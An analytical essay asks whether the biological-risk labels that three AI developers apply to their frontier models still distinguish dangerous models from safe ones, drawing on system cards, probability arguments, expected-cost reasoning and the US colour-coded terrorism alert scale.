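# Do biological-risk labels on frontier AI models still carry information, and could a red line rest on them?

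## How three companies came to label their models as biological risks

A biological-risk label is a developer's public statement that it treats an AI model as able, or nearly able, to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have made such statements about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Each company first did so between May and August 2025, and none had shown that its model could give such help.

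By October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were applying the labels even to their small, cheap models. Companies now give the labels to nearly every leading model, which may make them uninformative, or may be accurate because most leading models can now do what the labels describe. An outsider cannot tell which from the label alone.

### Thresholds, uplift and two kinds of evidence

The labels come from safety policies that the companies wrote for themselves: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. The policies usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

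The companies try to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. A model's knowledge of biology is not in itself the main worry, because much of the relevant science is already in libraries and on the internet. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of participants the model and another group only the alternative, set both the same task and compare the scores. The result depends heavily on the alternative. A chatbot may help people much more than a textbook does but no more than a rival chatbot that anyone can already use.

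Rule-out evidence shows that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in evidence shows that it is above. While models are weak, rule-out evidence is fairly easy to get, because a model that fails written questions about basic laboratory problems is unlikely to be of much use to a weapon maker. Passing the same questions proves much less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the information in the company's multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. Rule-in evidence has to come from something closer to the real activity, such as trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model, and these take much longer than a written test.

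Eventually a model does too well on the tests for the company to rule out that it has reached a threshold, even though nobody has shown that it has. A precautionary label is one that a company applies at this stage, because it cannot show that the model is below the threshold. The companies' policies handle this situation differently. Anthropic must apply the stronger safeguards both to a model that has reached a threshold and to one that it has "not yet determined" to be far enough below. Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), adds a safety margin for uncertainty and has a formal category for models that it "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, and the company's leadership makes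 the final decision. In practice, OpenAI has handled uncertain cases by announcing that it is "treating" a model as High, the lower of its two thresholds in each risk area.

### The three lower thresholds

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a threshold, then called CBRN-3, for models that could "significantly assist" people with "basic STEM backgrounds" in making, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. Its current lower threshold, CB-1, leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. A public page summarising the company's model reports (Anthropic, 2026) describes CB-1 as significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making known chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic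 damage".

OpenAI set its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and judges that assistance relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

Google DeepMind has changed its threshold, CBRN Uplift Level 1, since it first reported a model near it. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) defined the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", making the actor substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event. A footnote gave the baseline as not using generative AI. In September 2025 the company revised its framework, and the threshold became uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" in a set of reference scenarios, resulting in additional expected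 harm at severe scale.

The three companies' thresholds are similar, but a model could cross one and not another. Anthropic and OpenAI define the person being helped by how much training they have, while Google DeepMind defines them by their resources. A trained biologist with no money would be a low-resourced actor under Google DeepMind's definition but not a novice under OpenAI's. OpenAI's threshold covers only known threats, as Anthropic's now does. Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow and doesn't mention whether the weapon is new.

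The baselines also differ, which probably matters more. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind's original baseline excluded generative AI. Both therefore count help as uplift even if a person could now get it from a competing chatbot. A model can cross such a threshold without being better than its rivals, and the gap between models and a fixed baseline widens as models improve. OpenAI does consider what other developers have released when it decides how strong its safeguards need to be, but this doesn't change the threshold. Anthropic's definition names no baseline. The control group in its trials had basic internet resources, and Anthropic said its new safeguards were aimed at help beyond what is possible "without large language models".

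In 2025, all three companies also relied on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" without attaching numbers to them. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests, as signs that a model may have reached a threshold, but it makes the actual determination by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The other two companies decide in essentially the same way.

### The first labels, May to August 2025

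Anthropic had released its earlier models under its baseline safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). In February 2025 it judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the biological threshold to release under ASL-2 as well, but it noted some improvement on proxy tasks and expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. According to its May report, Anthropic decided after that launch to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before they were required, and it expected to improve them through use.

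That next model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 as the first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger set of safeguards. By then Anthropic had evidence to support the plan. Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic also ran a controlled trial in which participants worked on the planning and acquisition stages of a bioweapons scenario. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13 for the control group, 42% ± 11 with Claude Sonnet 4 (about 1.7 times the control score) and 63% ± 13 with Opus 4 (about 2.5 times).

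Sonnet 4 came out at the same time as Opus 4 and stayed under ASL-2, so this first label separated two models of the same generation. The trial only partly supports that separation. Opus 4 is well clear of the control group, but its range overlaps slightly with Sonnet 4's, and Sonnet 4's overlaps slightly with the control group's. Anthropic also relied on other evidence. It reported that Opus 4 was stronger in expert red-teaming, where specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model, and in multi-step work with tools, and that Sonnet 4 did not approach the levels of concern.

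Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but it could not rule out the need. It wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if further evaluation showed that the model was below the threshold. It did determine that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4.

Two months later OpenAI applied its first High label in biology to ChatGPT agent, a product that combined a research tool with a web browser and a terminal. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and that it had chosen a precautionary approach. Anthropic lacked the evidence to rule out that its model had reached the threshold, whereas OpenAI lacked conclusive evidence that its model had reached it, which is equally true of a model nowhere near the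 threshold. OpenAI's label therefore depends on its further argument that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that recent gains, though each looked minor, could together carry a model across. This argument has some force, because if capability rises in small steps, a developer that waits for a conspicuous jump may never apply the label.

ChatGPT agent's test results are consistent with its being near the boundary for a biological-risk label. On 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored no higher than earlier models, although every model tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other models but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On a third set, about practical know-how that people in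 a field rarely write down, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, found that it performed roughly like its predecessor, o3, except on tasks where gathering and comparing many sources helped. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's testers considered this a new ability that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

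OpenAI also gave seven outside experts three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They saw the greatest benefit for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment. Less experienced users, such as undergraduates with some biology, would still need practical skill, and the model made mistakes that could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The experts still considered a resourceful, persistent novice a real threat, but the clearest evidence of uplift was for people at the upper edge of OpenAI's definition of a novice or beyond it.

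Google DeepMind made a weaker claim than the other two companies. It sets an alert threshold below each CCL. A model that reaches this threshold on early tests may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. The company left open whether the model had reached the CCL, pending further study, and added safeguards in the meantime as a precaution.

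Deep Think scored higher than the next best Gemini model on all the multiple-choice benchmarks. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate. Google concluded that the model gave uplift in some stages of some paths to harm, but also found gaps in the information it provided. Google withheld the details of its threat scenarios to prevent misuse, so outsiders could see that the model had triggered an alert but could not check how far it was from the CCL.

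### A flag that Google DeepMind cleared

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL), but that later analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met". It assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below both the CCL and the alert threshold, but kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well as Deep Think on the biology benchmarks that Google DeepMind published, with significantly better results on one family of laboratory-related questions and no significant change on a virology test. But the company had rewritten the threshold between the two assessments. It said that the new framework looks more directly at the additional harm a model might cause in the real world and less at capability in isolation, and that the alert threshold was now better calibrated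 to such harm. Expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mainly saved time and that its answers lacked the detail that actors with few or moderate resources would need. An outside tester agreed and reported that the model was minimally useful, and sometimes counterproductive, for people with less technical training. The company also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial that tested an earlier Gemini model with novices.

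That evidence supports the lower rating. But the company had changed its measure as well as its model, so a reader who sees only that Deep Think set off the alert and Gemini 3 Pro did not would wrongly infer that Gemini 3 Pro had less knowledge.

Of the cases in the three companies' published reports on the models discussed here, Deep Think comes closest to a withdrawal. Google DeepMind had never said that Deep Think was at the CCL, so it resolved a doubt in the model's favour rather than retracting a finding. Anthropic reserved the option of returning a model from ASL-3 to ASL-2 but has not used it for any model on its summary page, which still lists the since-retired Opus 4 under ASL-3.

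### From the largest models to the smallest

Within weeks, OpenAI extended its High label to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 7 August, repeated the sentence about the lack of definitive evidence. OpenAI did not apply the label to its faster models for everyday conversation until May 2026, when its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model to be treated as High in biology. The passages announcing that label no longer contain the sentence about evidence.

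The scores published with that label do not establish that the model is a biological risk. GPT-5.5 Instant and the models OpenAI compared it with all scored above the median domain expert on the 350 virology questions, but below the experts' consensus score of 54% on the laboratory protocols. OpenAI now put the human baseline for the virology questions at 22.1%, but had earlier cited an average of 40%, so claims from the two years that models beat people on this test are not equivalent.

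In July 2026, OpenAI applied the biological-risk label to all three models in a new family at once. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI also applied the label to the updated versions of Sol and Luna that it released in August.

Anthropic also extended its labels to smaller models over a similar period. It applied ASL-3 to Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model from September 2025, because it could not clearly rule out the risk. Haiku 4.5, a small model released a month later, scored below the unlabelled Sonnet 4 in most categories of testing, and Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 because it concluded that it had ruled out the need. A year later it applied CB-1 to the next small model on its list, Haiku 5.5. Because that model was not at the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests, without the experts and human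 participants it uses for stronger models. On four of these tests, Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or exceeded Sonnet 5, which already had the label, but scored below Opus 5.

The table gives the main cases after Deep Think. "Unconfirmed" means that the documents named here do not settle a model's biological-risk status, so the model may still have reached a threshold.

| Date | Company | Model | Size class | Biological label | The company's wording or finding |
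|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | Main reasoning model | High | No "definitive evidence"; "precautionary approach" |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Medium | ASL-3 | "Cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" |
| Oct 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small | None (ASL-2) | Need for ASL-3 "ruled out" |
| Nov 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Large | None | Below the alert threshold; "CCL not reached" |
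| May 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fast everyday model | High | "Treating this launch as High capability" |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Medium | CB-1 | "We think it is capable" of such help |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagship | High | "Treating" as High |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | Lower-cost | High | "Treating" as High |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | Fastest and cheapest | High | "Treating" as High |
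| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Large | CB-1 | "Difficult to say with full confidence" |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Large | CB-1 | As capable as models "conservatively treated" so |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | CB-1 | "Able to significantly help" |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Small | CB-1 | Treated as "meeting our CB-1 threshold" |
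| By Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Flagship | Unconfirmed | Critical in cybersecurity |
| Late 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 models | Various | Unconfirmed | |
| Late 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 models | Various | Unconfirmed | |
| Late 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Largest | Unconfirmed | |

A label needs to be reported with its risk area. OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, the higher threshold, but this was for cybersecurity and implies nothing about biology. Google DeepMind's safety page links to one full framework report, which shows that Gemini 3 Pro reached neither the alert threshold nor the CCL. The report doesn't show whether later Gemini models did. At least one leading model of late 2025 therefore had no biological label, while Anthropic and OpenAI were labelling theirs.

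The last column of the table also shows how much Anthropic's confidence has varied under a single label. In June 2026 it wrote that it thought Sonnet 5 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons. In July it wrote of the stronger Opus 5 that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passed the threshold. It repeated that doubt in its summary of Mythos 5.1 in September, but in the system card for the same model it judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities.

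Much of this variation arises because Anthropic now assigns the label largely by comparing new models with earlier ones. It labelled Opus 5 because the model was more capable overall than earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to help. It treated Sonnet 5 in the same way as Sonnet 4.6, which it had released under ASL-3 after automated tests placed that model at or below the level of Opus 4.6. These comparisons go back to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had neither ruled in nor ruled out. There was some new evidence along the way. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 could give information relevant to CB-1 that would save even experts substantial time, although the CB-1 threshold is about enabling people with basic training.

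## The view that the labels no longer tell models apart

Anthropic compares each new model with an earlier labelled one, so if models keep improving, every new one will match or beat some labelled predecessor and get the label too. On one view, this has already happened, or nearly, and the labels no longer help anyone tell a dangerous model from a safe one. This view rests on how often safe models get the label, so it could be right even if the companies are honest and some of the models are dangerous.

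### How much a label can reveal

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Take "dangerous" to mean that a model really could give the help that a threshold describes, and "safe" to mean that it couldn't. The rule is then:

odds of danger after seeing the label = odds before × (share of dangerous models with the label ÷ share of safe models with the label)

If dangerous models get the label eight times as often as safe ones, seeing it on a model multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by eight. The label doesn't change those odds if safe and dangerous models get it equally often, however alarming its wording.

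Suppose 4 of 20 models are dangerous, so a model picked at random has a 0.20 chance of being dangerous. If developers label the 4 dangerous models and 2 safe ones, a dangerous model is 8 times as likely as a safe one to have the label, and a labelled model has a 0.67 chance of being dangerous. If they label the 4 dangerous models and 14 safe ones, the ratio falls from 8 to 1.14 and the chance falls to 0.22, barely above the original 0.20.

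Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In the example, uncertainty about whether a random model is dangerous starts at 0.722 bits, less than for a coin toss because "safe" is the better guess. When 6 models have the label, an outsider who checks it is certain about the 14 without it but still has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about each of the 6. Averaged over all 20 models, the remaining uncertainty is 0.275 bits, so the label removes about 0.45 bits. When 18 models have the label, it removes about 0.03 bits.

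| Dangerous models (of 20) | Labelled models | Chance that a labelled model is dangerous | Uncertainty before checking the label, in bits | Information the label carries, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Outsiders don't know how many models are dangerous, but they can calculate the most information a label could carry from the share of models that have it. A label applied to half the models in a group can carry at most 1 bit about each model. A label applied to 18 of 20 models can carry at most 0.47 bits, and one applied to all of them can carry none.

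Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, listed four models under ASL-3 and four under ASL-2. On the summary page that Anthropic updated in October, the six entries released from July onwards, from Opus 5 to Haiku 5.5, all have the CB-1 label, so the label cannot tell those models apart, even if their biological risks differ. The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, since three of the four ASL-2 models in February were older ones that Anthropic had already superseded. The label still separates the models of 2026 from those of 2024, but that is of little use to a regulator or customer comparing the 2026 models with one another.

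### Inflation and saturation

The last two rows of the table look identical to anyone who sees only the labels. In one, all 20 models have the label but only 4 are dangerous, so the label is wrong for 16 models and doesn't help identify the 4. In the other, all 20 are dangerous, so the label is correct for every model and there are no harmless models to distinguish from the dangerous ones.

Labels can spread through inflation, when developers need less evidence to apply one, or through saturation, when more models really have the ability it describes. A more demanding test could make the labels distinguish between models again after inflation, but after saturation every model would pass any test for the same level of ability.

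A company that puts a precautionary label on a safe model, writing "we cannot rule this out", has not misdescribed the model, because the statement is about the company's evidence. But an outsider learns nothing about the model from the label if the company would write the same sentence about every model it releases.

Distinguishing inflation from saturation requires evidence beyond the labels. If developers are attaching the label after less testing than before, that points to inflation. If new models succeed at realistic tasks that the first labelled models failed, that points to saturation. Both can happen at once, and fixed baselines make some saturation likely. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline for uplift.

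### CB-1 as a default

The same document, dated 28 May 2026, contains the clearest evidence that a label no longer depends on a test. Anthropic wrote that it already applied CB-1 protections "by default to new models at the public frontier". The quote is about safeguards, but in practice Anthropic applies the label and the safeguards together. If a company applies a label by default, safe and dangerous frontier models get it equally often, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the label doesn't help tell them apart.

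Anthropic made the remark while explaining an odd result. On an automated test related to DNA order screening, Opus 4.8 received a pass in seven cases out of ten, while Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, received none. Anthropic believed that the grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. It doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the result did not affect the label. Anthropic had focused on developing more informative tests for CB-2, the higher threshold, and hoped to improve the CB-1 tests later.

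Anthropic also said that when a model passes a threshold and has adequate safeguards, the company may in future publish less detail on whether the model really crossed it, because that question is "less load-bearing" for its assessment of overall risk. This is reasonable from the company's side, since the risk depends on both the model and its safeguards. But outsiders who use the label to learn about the model's abilities would also lose the analysis behind it.

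Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, reasoning that Mythos Preview was stronger and had already had the full set. It concluded that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, but that Opus 4.8's results were "consistent with" significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic commits itself to little by saying "consistent with", because a safe model could have produced the same scores.

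Anthropic had expressed the same doubt a month earlier. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the companies' policies in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and quote the Opus 4.7 system card, in which Anthropic finds it "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1. They take this to mean that Anthropic considers the threshold too loosely specified to judge. They also report that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy named in advance the evaluations whose results would show that a model had crossed a threshold, whereas the April 2026 version leaves the decision to each model's system card. Deciding case by case gives outsiders no way to estimate how often a safe model would be wrongly judged to have crossed, which they could at least do if the company fixed the cutoff in advance.

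Anthropic still distinguishes between models that share a label, but it does so through their safeguards. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are all CB-1, and none is CB-2. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also limit access to biology research that could be used for harm as well as good, while the other two have the narrower set built for Opus 5. Anthropic made this distinction because it estimates that Opus 5.5 is much more capable than the other two of helping to develop new weapons.

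These statements are strong evidence about Anthropic but much weaker evidence about other developers. OpenAI labeled all three sizes of GPT-5.6 at once, which fits the same pattern, but it could just as well have judged three capable models separately.

### Why ruling out tends to work in one direction

The Opus 4 label shows how a rule-out standard can become a default without anyone deciding that it should. In its February report, Anthropic compared the results of its 2025 trial with a mark of 2.8 times the control group's score. Opus 4 had reached 2.53 times, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. The model was below the mark, but not conclusively, because the mark corresponds to a score of 70%, which was within Opus 4's margin of error. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards.

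From then on, Anthropic required ASL-3 for any model that automated tests showed to have general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It reserved the expensive human trials for models below the frontier, where the result could still decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. It did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, its flagship by February 2026, and instead reported Opus 4's result in the newer model's column. This was a sensible use of the testing budget, but it meant that Anthropic gave a frontier model the ASL-3 label without running the one test that might have shown the label to be unnecessary.

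More trials might not have cleared the model anyway. Anthropic gave several reasons why it remained uncertain about Opus 4 and later models. It doesn't know how skilled the people who would attempt such an attack are, experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters, and researchers have to test models on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Only the last of these reasons concerns the tests, and none is specific to one model, so they all apply equally to the next release. Failing the easy tests settles these doubts for a weak model, but for a model that passes, there may be no practical test that could settle them.

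Companies also have reason to label models that are probably safe. Suppose a company thinks that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be *k* times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. To minimise its expected losses, it should apply the label whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). If *k* is 99, the threshold is 1%, so the company should label a model that it believes is 95% likely to be safe. Once it has built the safeguards, extending them to another model is less of a burden, so *k* rises and the threshold falls. A company can therefore follow this rule in good faith and end up labelling every model it makes.

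Comparison with earlier models can support a label, a point that is easy to miss in the critics' argument. If there was some chance that Opus 4 was dangerous, the chance is at least as great for a model that outperforms it in every relevant respect. The label on Opus 5.5 may therefore be better founded than the label on Opus 4, even though it rests on less new evidence from human trials of this kind. The label becomes more likely to be true as models improve, but it also becomes less useful for telling them apart.

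The argument from comparison is weaker for small models such as Haiku 5.5. Anthropic compared it with Sonnet 5, which had itself been labelled by comparison. The tests measure only part of the ability, and each model in such a chain can be slightly weaker than the one before, until the last is much weaker than the first. The published scores don't show that this has happened to Haiku 5.5, but they can't rule it out.

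A developer can still rule a model out if it is willing to do the extra work and has a reason to want the answer. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after further analysis, although it also rewrote its threshold in the meantime. A developer has less reason to seek an answer if it has already built the safeguards and applies them to all its models.

### Who holds this view

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Several critics have made parts of it, but none of those discussed here has made all of it. The calculation in bits is an illustration, not a published estimate.

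In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who writes as thezvi, agreed that Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3. But he thought the procedure "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliably correct answers for Opus 5. One can accept that criticism and still think the labels are informative, at least for now. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he summarised Anthropic's biology finding for the next model by saying that the company had been comfortable with Mythos and this model was weaker. He also argued that a test on which nearly every model does well should be made harder, even if most of them deserve a high grade, because one still wants to know where each stands. That is very close to the argument about labels, but he was writing about tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, so applying his point to biological labels extends what he said.

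Anterola and colleagues object that companies often rely on private tests, so third parties can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold or compare one company's claims with another's. A company can then justify its own pace of release while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'. A label that outsiders can't check could still track danger closely, so this objection doesn't show that the labels are uninformative. But the two problems make each other worse, because outsiders who can't inspect the tests have only the labels to go on, and the labels are becoming uniform.

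Their paper also suggests that the problem is the evidence, not the use of labels. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, which they describe as a functioning commitment, with a trigger set in advance, a result that clearly crossed it, and documented consequences. In biology, they found the public evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

### A precedent: the colour-coded terrorism alerts

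The United States had a public warning scale with a similar problem from 2002 to 2011. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government introduced five colours, from green for a low risk of terrorist attack to red for a severe one. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Officials raised it to orange several times and to red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain.

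In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security asked a task force to review its colour-coded threat scale. The task force found that the scale worked reasonably well for institutions such as government bodies and companies, but poorly for the general public, who were indifferent to it and lacked confidence in it. It recommended reducing the five levels to three. In 2011 the department replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a stated date.

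Officials faced much the same incentives as a company with a rule-out standard. An official who lowered the level shortly before an attack would take the blame, while one who left it at yellow risked very little. The years at yellow are also ambiguous in the same way as a universal CB-1 label. The threat may have been elevated throughout, in which case the colour was accurate every day but people learned nothing new from it.

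The comparison has limits. The country had only one colour at a time, so the scale could inform people only by changing, whereas labels can also inform them by differing between models on the same day. Yellow also required little of the public beyond vigilance, while CB-1 commits Anthropic to specific safeguards. The department's solution is still instructive. It gave each alert its own content, rather than trying to define yellow more strictly, and made somebody decide on a set date whether to renew the alert, but biological labels have no expiry date.

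### What a missing label can still tell

The best reply to this view is that a label carried by nearly every model can still work well for marking the exceptions. In the example with 18 labels, finding that a model has the label raises the probability of danger only from 0.20 to 0.22, while finding that it lacks the label lowers the probability to zero. The two models without a label account for more than nine-tenths of the 0.03 bits of information.

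Test results supported Anthropic's early exceptions, such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wrote in February that models in this group add little catastrophic risk because they could give attackers only limited help, "even if fully accessible to them". This claim is stronger and more specific than anything Anthropic says about whether its labelled models have crossed CB-1, and later evidence could prove it wrong.

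The reply gets weaker as the exceptions disappear, and Haiku 5.5, one of the models most likely to be another exception, was not one. The reply also depends on the developer having tested the model and being prepared to label it if the results were bad, since a model can just as easily lack a label because nobody tested it.

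## The view that a label is a trigger for safeguards, not a measurement

A company can accept that its label does little to distinguish one frontier model from another and still defend applying it. It can argue that the label records a decision to add safeguards, which it has to make before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. That decision should then be judged by whether the safeguards were worth their drawbacks given what the company knew at the time, even if the model later proves harmless.

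### Acting before the evidence is in

Anthropic made this case to general readers in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company describes AI-assisted biological attacks as improbable but potentially very severe, and notes that its staff disagree about the size of the risk. It is particularly worried about biology because a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and because laboratory equipment and materials have become easier to get, so lack of knowledge is now a larger part of what holds attackers back.

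In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that chemical and biological terrorist attacks have so far been rare, with limited casualties, and that estimates of how much AI changes the odds are very uncertain. It decided that the possible damage justified acting anyway, citing estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and cost $13.8 trillion in lost output. Counting only the lost output, a model that raised the annual chance of a comparable disaster by 0.01 percentage points would add about $1.4 billion a year in expected damage. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi quotes and agrees with a similar estimate from the company's August report, that a 1% annual chance of such an event could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage.

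The reasoning also has support outside the companies. Teran, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for labelling ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence, and presented this as a model for other developers. Teran endorsed the decision to act early but left open whether the safeguards would work. The open questions included how well they would resist attempts to get around them, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access, and how quickly it could catch a malicious user.

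### The cost rule

The argument can be written as a comparison of two expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm to expect if it is dangerous and unprotected, *s* the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the useful work they block. Then:

expected loss without safeguards = *p* × *H*

expected loss with safeguards = *p* × *H* × (1 − *s*) + *C*

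The second is smaller when *p* × *H* × *s* is greater than *C*, so the company should apply safeguards when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*H* × *s*).

Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit, the harm is 125 units and the safeguards prevent 80% of it. The preventable harm is then 100 units, and the company should apply them whenever the probability of danger is above 1%.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Expected loss without safeguards | Expected loss with safeguards | Better choice |
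|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.63 | 1.13 | No safeguards |
| 1% | 1.25 | 1.25 | Either |
| 3% | 3.75 | 1.75 | Safeguards |
| 90% | 112.5 | 23.5 | Safeguards |

The cutoff matches the earlier example, in which leaving a dangerous model unprotected was 99 times as bad as protecting a safe one.

An outsider who sees the label and knows the company's estimates of harm and cost can infer only that the company puts the probability above 1%. The models in the last two rows get the same label, although one is probably safe and the other is almost certainly dangerous. Without the company's estimates, an outsider doesn't know the cutoff either.

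Reusing existing filters lowers the cutoff for applying the label. Improving the filters also lowers it, because better filters prevent more harm for the same money. Progress in safeguards can therefore cause label inflation even if the company reasons correctly.

But a company that follows the rule still has to estimate the probability more closely. Even with safeguards, the expected loss in the last row is more than 13 times that in the row above. A company that knows only that the probability is above the cutoff can decide to switch on the safeguards, but it can't tell whether they are enough.

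### What the labels switched on

Under its earlier baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic's early tests suggested that the classifiers could substantially reduce successful jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) with a moderate increase in computing costs.

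ASL-3 also brought tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who stole them could run the model without its filters. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. It aimed these at sophisticated non-state attackers. In February 2026, its claim that the weights would be difficult to steal still excluded state-backed attackers and sophisticated insiders.

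Some legitimate users need answers that the classifiers block. By February Anthropic had exempted certain customers after vetting them by hand. These included a large life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and users of a government product that runs only on classified US networks. Anthropic also paid outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak that worked across the whole subject, and on average more than 100 took part each month.

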